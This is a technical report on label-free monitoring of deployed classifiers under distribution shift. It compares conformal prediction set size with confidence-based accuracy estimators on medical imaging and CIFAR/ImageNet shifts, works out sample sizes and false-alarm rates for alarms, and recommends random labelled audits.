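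estimated accuracy = average over x of (total probability of the labels in x's set ÷ number of labels in x's set).

The hospital scan with the LAC set {A, B} and probabilities of 0.52 and 0.24 contributes 0.38, the average of the two, to the accuracy estimate. A one-label set contributes the model's confidence. Larger sets therefore lower the estimate, and if every set contains the top label, the estimate can't exceed average confidence. The lower estimate helps when the model is overconfident. But if the probabilities are accurate, the model is right on 52% of scans like this one, so 38% is too low.

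The study compared this estimate with three that don't use prediction sets:

- **Average confidence** takes the mean confidence on the new inputs as the accuracy.
- **Difference of confidences** starts from the accuracy on labelled original data and adds the change in average confidence. It assumes that the gap between confidence and accuracy stays the same.
- **Average thresholded confidence** finds the cut-off for which the share of original inputs with higher confidence equals the accuracy on those inputs. Its estimate is the share of new inputs above that cut-off.

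Suppose the hospital's model was right on 80% of the original scans. Its average confidence across all the original scans was 0.90, and its confidence was above 0.70 on 80% of them. On the new scans, its average confidence is 0.84, and its confidence is above 0.70 on 71% of them. The three estimates of its accuracy on the new scans are then 84%, 74% and 71%.

*Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021) found that average confidence overestimated accuracy and proposed the difference of confidences instead. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022), Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues introduced thresholded confidence and found it two to four times as accurate as earlier methods.

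The table shows, in percentage points, how far each estimate was from the true accuracy in the experiments by Lu and colleagues, before and after temperature scaling. The averages in the last row were calculated for this report.

| Shift | True accuracy | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Thresholded confidence | Conformal, first variant | Conformal, second variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
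| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 | 83% → 71% | 19.7 → 6.0 | 18.4 → 4.8 | 19.8 → 1.6 | 19.9 → 8.6 | 16.2 → 15.7 |
| Skin conditions, new atlas | 37% → 51% | 21.4 → 3.7 | 23.2 → 2.4 | 35.9 → 2.2 | 17.3 → 0.8 | 1.1 → 8.7 |
| Mammograms, second scanner | 70% → 58% | 25.7 → 11.8 | 22.7 → 8.8 | 26.8 → 4.8 | 26.0 → 13.2 | 21.4 → 9.3 |
| Mammograms, third scanner | 70% → 68% | 19.2 → 6.7 | 16.7 → 2.4 | 22.5 → 3.2 | 19.4 → 6.9 | 17.1 → 3.8 |
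| Mammograms, fourth scanner | 70% → 51% | 31.8 → 17.3 | 28.8 → 14.3 | 32.1 → 5.6 | 32.7 → 20.1 | 24.4 → 14.4 |
| Mammograms, new institution | 67% → 52% | 36.8 → 15.7 | 20.5 → 8.2 | 35.8 → 9.6 | 26.3 → 16.8 | 21.1 → 11.7 |
| Tumour detection, new hospital | 99% → 85% | 9.8 → 7.7 | 20.9 → 4.1 | 12.9 → 8.0 | 8.8 → 7.9 | 11.8 → 4.2 |
| Average | | 23.5 → 9.8 | 21.6 → 6.4 | 26.5 → 5.0 | 21.5 → 10.6 | 16.2 → 9.7 |

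Before scaling, a conformal variant has the smallest error on five of the seven shifts, but the errors are mostly too large to be useful. *Confidence-Based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues, 2024) sets a minimum standard that the average error must be smaller than the actual change in accuracy. Here, assuming that accuracy had not changed would have given an average error of 12.6 points, which is smaller than that of every method before scaling.

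After scaling, all the methods beat that assumption on average. Thresholded confidence does best, and the conformal variants do about as well as plain average confidence. On CIFAR-10.1, an entropy-based version of thresholded confidence is off by only 0.7 points. A conformal variant has the smallest error only on the skin images, at 0.8 points. The model's accuracy rose on those images, so this result doesn't show that the method can measure a loss.

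Temperature scaling raised the second conformal variant's error on the skin images from 1.1 points to 8.7. Scaling probably removed most of the overconfidence, and averaging over the sets then lowered the estimate too far.

Labeling errors also make the paper's results hard to interpret. One conformal variant uses the original accuracy to set its coverage level, and the other uses average confidence on the new data. Both have the same name in six of the seven comparisons, so only their order suggests which is which.

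The printed algorithm for the first variant sets its cut-off using the model's top probabilities, but conformal prediction requires the probabilities of the true labels. If the model's accuracy is 83%, about 83% of the original images would have a top probability below this cut-off and get an empty set. The next step divides by the size of the set, which is zero for those images.

The printed formula for the difference of confidences has a similar problem, because it adds the *absolute* change. An estimate that starts at 83% could never fall, so it would miss by at least 12 points on CIFAR-10.1. The reported error after scaling is 4.8, so the experiments must have used a different formula. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) gives a formula with a signed difference, which allows the estimate to fall.

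### The best estimator is a kind of set size

Thresholded confidence is closely related to mean set size. As with LAC on two-label tasks, when the cut-off is above 0.5, mean set size equals the share of inputs whose confidence reaches the cut-off. Thresholded confidence uses the cut-off at which this share equals accuracy on the original data, and the share on new data is then its accuracy estimate. In the hospital example, a cut-off of 0.70 gives a mean set size of 0.80 on the original scans, which equals the accuracy there, and 0.71 on the new scans, which is the estimated accuracy.

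With such a cut-off, *smaller* sets mean lower accuracy, the reverse of the usual advice. The sets also lose their coverage guarantee, because the cut-off matches accuracy instead of a coverage target. Set size can be a good estimate of accuracy, but only if the team designs the sets for that purpose.

Even thresholded confidence doesn't always work. Kivimäki and colleagues proved that average confidence gives the correct accuracy on average if the model's probabilities are calibrated on the new data. They also tested the estimators on simulated data, using seven types of classifier and batches of 500 inputs. In one test, the accuracy of a logistic regression model fell from 91.7% to 88.7%. With recalibrated probabilities, average confidence was off by 1.1 points and thresholded confidence by 6.7, more than twice the 3-point drop in accuracy.

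Average confidence failed badly in another test, where its estimate was off by 15.4 points after the accuracy of naive Bayes, a simple model, fell from 80.1% to 51.8%. The recalibration had almost removed the model's calibration error on the original data, but the error returned under the shift. Kivimäki and colleagues also warn against relying on any of these estimators when concept shift is possible.

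Recent comparisons of label-free accuracy estimates mostly leave out set size. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) tested estimates on 197 shifts, including corrupted photographs and skin images from new institutions. The average error was 4.4 points for thresholded confidence, 7.3 for average confidence after temperature scaling and 10.4 for the difference of confidences. Fitting a separate temperature and cut-off for each predicted class reduced the error to 2.9 points.

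Li and colleagues mention conformal prediction but don't test it, because they think its sets "do not directly reflect the underlying model's performance". Most of the radar study's baselines are also based on confidence, as are several in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026). Neither study lists set size as a baseline. The overview *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) describes estimates based on confidence, reweighted data and agreement between models.

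A team could instead try to learn the relation between set size and accuracy by corrupting its own labelled images. But a relation learned from one kind of corruption can be badly wrong for another, as happened with ResNet-50 on the brightness and contrast images.

### How much the average varies by chance

An alarm has to go off when something is wrong, and not too often when nothing is, but it doesn't have to estimate accuracy. Mean set size varies by chance with the calibration sample and the new batch, even when the data haven't shifted.

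Dhillon, Deligiannidis and Rainforth (2023), in *On the Expected Size of Conformal Prediction Sets*, derived a formula for how the calibration sample affects expected set size. With nine calibration scans and an 80% target, the threshold is the eighth smallest score, so a label enters the set if at most seven calibration scores are below its own. Suppose a label's score is higher than 70% of true-label scores in general. The number of calibration scores below it then follows a binomial distribution, and the label would enter the set with about 80% of calibration samples. With 1,000 calibration scans, it would almost always enter.

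The expected set size is the sum of these chances over all labels, averaged over inputs. Dhillon and colleagues tested an estimate based on this formula on ten public datasets, using a 90% target. The estimate was typically within 0.01 labels of the average set size over 1,000 runs for LAC, and within 0.05 for APS. A team can estimate its expected set size before deployment without repeating the procedure many times, but the estimate only applies to data without a shift.

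*Semi-Supervised Conformal Prediction With Unlabeled Nonconformity Score* (2025) found that with fewer calibration examples, set sizes varied more between runs and unusually large averages became more common. This variation doesn't cause false alarms if the team keeps the threshold fixed and uses the same one for its reference data.

The second source of variation is the new batch, which may contain more hard inputs than usual by chance. If σ is the standard deviation of set size between inputs and δ is the change to detect, a two-sided test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting the change with about

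n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ ÷ δ)² inputs.

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution's values for the 5% level and the 80% chance. For a standard deviation of 1 and a change of 0.1 labels, n is about 785. This assumes the team knows the usual mean exactly. If the team estimates the mean from a reference sample as large as the new batch, each sample needs about 1,570 inputs.

The results from Dhillon and colleagues give realistic standard deviations, from 0.12 to 0.44 labels for LAC and from 0.31 to 2.63 for APS. The highest APS value comes from a task with the 26 letters of the alphabet. The table applies the formula to that task and to ViT-B on ImageNet-V2. The standard deviations for ViT-B are assumptions, because Kasa and Taylor don't report them.

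| Sets | Standard deviation | Change to detect | Inputs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, LAC | 0.32 | 0.1 | about 80 |
| Letters, APS | 2.63 | 0.1 | about 5,430 |
| ViT-B on ImageNet-V2, LAC | 0.44 (assumed) | 0.03 | about 1,690 |
| ViT-B on ImageNet-V2, APS | 20 (assumed) | 4.5 | about 155 |

APS sizes vary more than LAC sizes, so a change of 0.1 labels is much harder to detect with APS. But APS sizes respond more strongly to some shifts. On ImageNet-V2, they grew so much that APS would probably have needed far fewer images to detect the shift, even with a large standard deviation. The normal approximation is only rough for APS, because a few inputs can have very large sets.

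These numbers also assume that the inputs are independent. If each patient has five scans, and the correlation between set sizes for the same patient is 0.5, the variance of the average is three times as large and the team needs about 2,355 scans instead of 785.

Repeated testing makes a false alarm more likely. A hospital that runs a 5% test every week has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year without any shift, if the weeks are independent. Dividing the 5% among 52 weekly tests keeps this chance at or below 5%, but increases the batch needed from 785 scans to about 1,700. Industrial control charts often set their limits at three standard deviations, which would give about a 13% chance of a false alarm per year with weekly batches.

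Some methods add evidence with each new input instead of waiting for a fixed batch. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) describes a problem with older versions, which compare each new score with all earlier ones. After a shift, the comparison includes shifted scores, so later ones start to look normal. A newer version avoids this by always comparing with the same reference data. A team that tracks set size should also keep its original reference, because comparing each month only with the previous one could hide a slow change.

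### A change in size is not a loss of accuracy

With a fixed threshold, a significant change in mean set size is evidence that the inputs have changed, but the model may be as accurate on the new inputs as on the old ones.

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes testing whether the data distribution has changed from testing whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerance the team chose in advance. The second test needs labels from the new data. An alarm on set size is a test of the first kind, although the team wants to know whether performance has fallen too far.

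With large batches, the test from the last section can detect changes too small to matter. With 100,000 inputs and a standard deviation of 1, it would usually detect a change of 0.009 labels, which hardly any team would care about. Teams should therefore also decide how large a change must be to matter.

Some shifts don't reduce performance. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, therefore designed an alarm based on disagreement between models that is meant to go off only when a shift makes the deployed model worse. They report few false alarms under harmless shifts.

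An older method is closer to an alarm on set size. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) counts the inputs that fall in a classifier's region of uncertainty. When there are two labels, counting the prediction sets that contain both does the same thing, with a region that depends on the conformal threshold. On datasets with artificial drift and on cybersecurity data, the method gave far fewer false alarms than detectors that used only the inputs, and performed about as well as a detector that had all the labels.

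This is good evidence that counting uncertain inputs can work. But like set size, the method fails to detect concept shift and confident errors.

### Are conformal alarms blunt and late?

Dolin and colleagues argue against relying on conformal prediction to monitor clinical models. They call its signal "often blunt" because it doesn't distinguish covariate shift from concept shift or identify the patients affected. They also think the signal comes too late, after the sets have grown and performance has already fallen.

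The criticism that mean set size gives a late alarm is too mild in some cases and too harsh in others. In the liver toxicity study the sets never grew, and ViT-B's LAC sets shrank on the contrast images, so an alarm triggered by larger sets would never have gone off in either case.

The criticism is too harsh when the sets do grow, as in the prostate study by Olsson and colleagues. Suppose rare tissue starts to make up a tenth of the biopsies at a clinic that previously saw only ordinary tissue. From the study's figures, accuracy would fall from 98.2% to about 95.9%, and the share of two-label sets would rise from 22% to about 28%. Detecting that rise with 80% probability would take about 420 unlabeled biopsies. Detecting the fall in accuracy would take about 350 biopsies with confirmed diagnoses. If diagnoses take months, an alarm based on set size would come first.

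Any method that needs data from after the shift has some delay, including the tests that Dolin and colleagues prefer, which compare the old and new inputs directly. Those tests could detect a shift that leaves set size unchanged, but they could also raise an alarm when a change in the inputs doesn't affect accuracy.

The criticism also applies less to conformal methods that monitor p-values instead of set size, because they don't need the sets to grow. For example, the test that detected new scanners in the prostate study didn't use set size.

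Dolin and colleagues are right that set size is a blunt signal, and no adjustment will make it respond to pure concept shift. A team can partly fix the problem with subgroups by calculating set sizes separately for each scanner, clinic or age group. But each group then has fewer inputs, and running more tests produces more false alarms.

### Designing a better alarm

The hospital should test for smaller sets as well as larger ones, because LAC sets can shrink when accuracy falls. It should also count the sets of each size, including empty ones. In the earlier example with 100 scans, the small drop in the mean could easily have been due to chance, but these counts would have clearly shown the 30 new empty sets.

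Adding a second score takes almost no extra work, since LAC and APS use the same probabilities and calibration data. They also fail in different ways. APS detected the contrast corruption that shrank ViT-B's LAC sets, while LAC responded more strongly than APS to the watermark that caused ResNet-50 to make wrong predictions.

If only the APS sets grow, however, the team can't tell how serious the problem is, because a change in the unlikely labels alone can enlarge them. The disagreement is a reason to check some labels. Average confidence and thresholded confidence are also worth recording, since they need no prediction sets.

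Each additional measure can cause false alarms of its own. If the hospital tests five measures at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 25% per batch. Testing each at the 1% level limits this to 5%.

The most important addition is a small labelled audit, which checks the model's answers on a random sample of new inputs. For ViT-B on ImageNet-V2, about 100 labelled photographs would give an 80% chance of detecting the fall in accuracy from 84.6% to 74.0%. Using the average LAC set size instead would take roughly 1,690 unlabelled photographs, and the result would not show that accuracy had fallen. Smaller losses need larger audits, such as about 320 labels to detect a fall from 90% to 85%.

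*Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026) examines how many labels an evaluation needs. For a fresh random sample, the number grows with the inverse square of the error the team will accept, so halving the error takes four times as many labels. The paper also proves that estimating how often a model is wrong requires a minimum number of labels, even with unlimited unlabelled data.

An audit needs randomly chosen inputs as well as enough of them. A hospital that saved effort by reusing diagnoses from radiologists who already review scans with large or empty sets would not have a random sample. In the AWS demonstration, accuracy was 59.6% on questions with larger sets but 80.0% overall, so an audit of only the larger sets would have underestimated accuracy by about 20 percentage points. It would also have missed confident errors, where the set contains a single wrong label.

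Dolin and colleagues suggest choosing the inputs where models are most uncertain, because performance is often worst there. Such a sample could have the same gap. A better option is to take separate random samples from the one-label sets and from the rest, then weight the two accuracies by how common each kind of set is. For example, if 90% of the sets have one label, and the model is right on 85% of the sample from those sets and 60% of the other sample, overall accuracy is about 0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 60% = 82.5%.

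The hospital should run these audits on a regular schedule, even if no alarm has gone off, because they can detect accuracy losses that leave set size unchanged. An alarm can prompt an extra audit between the scheduled ones.
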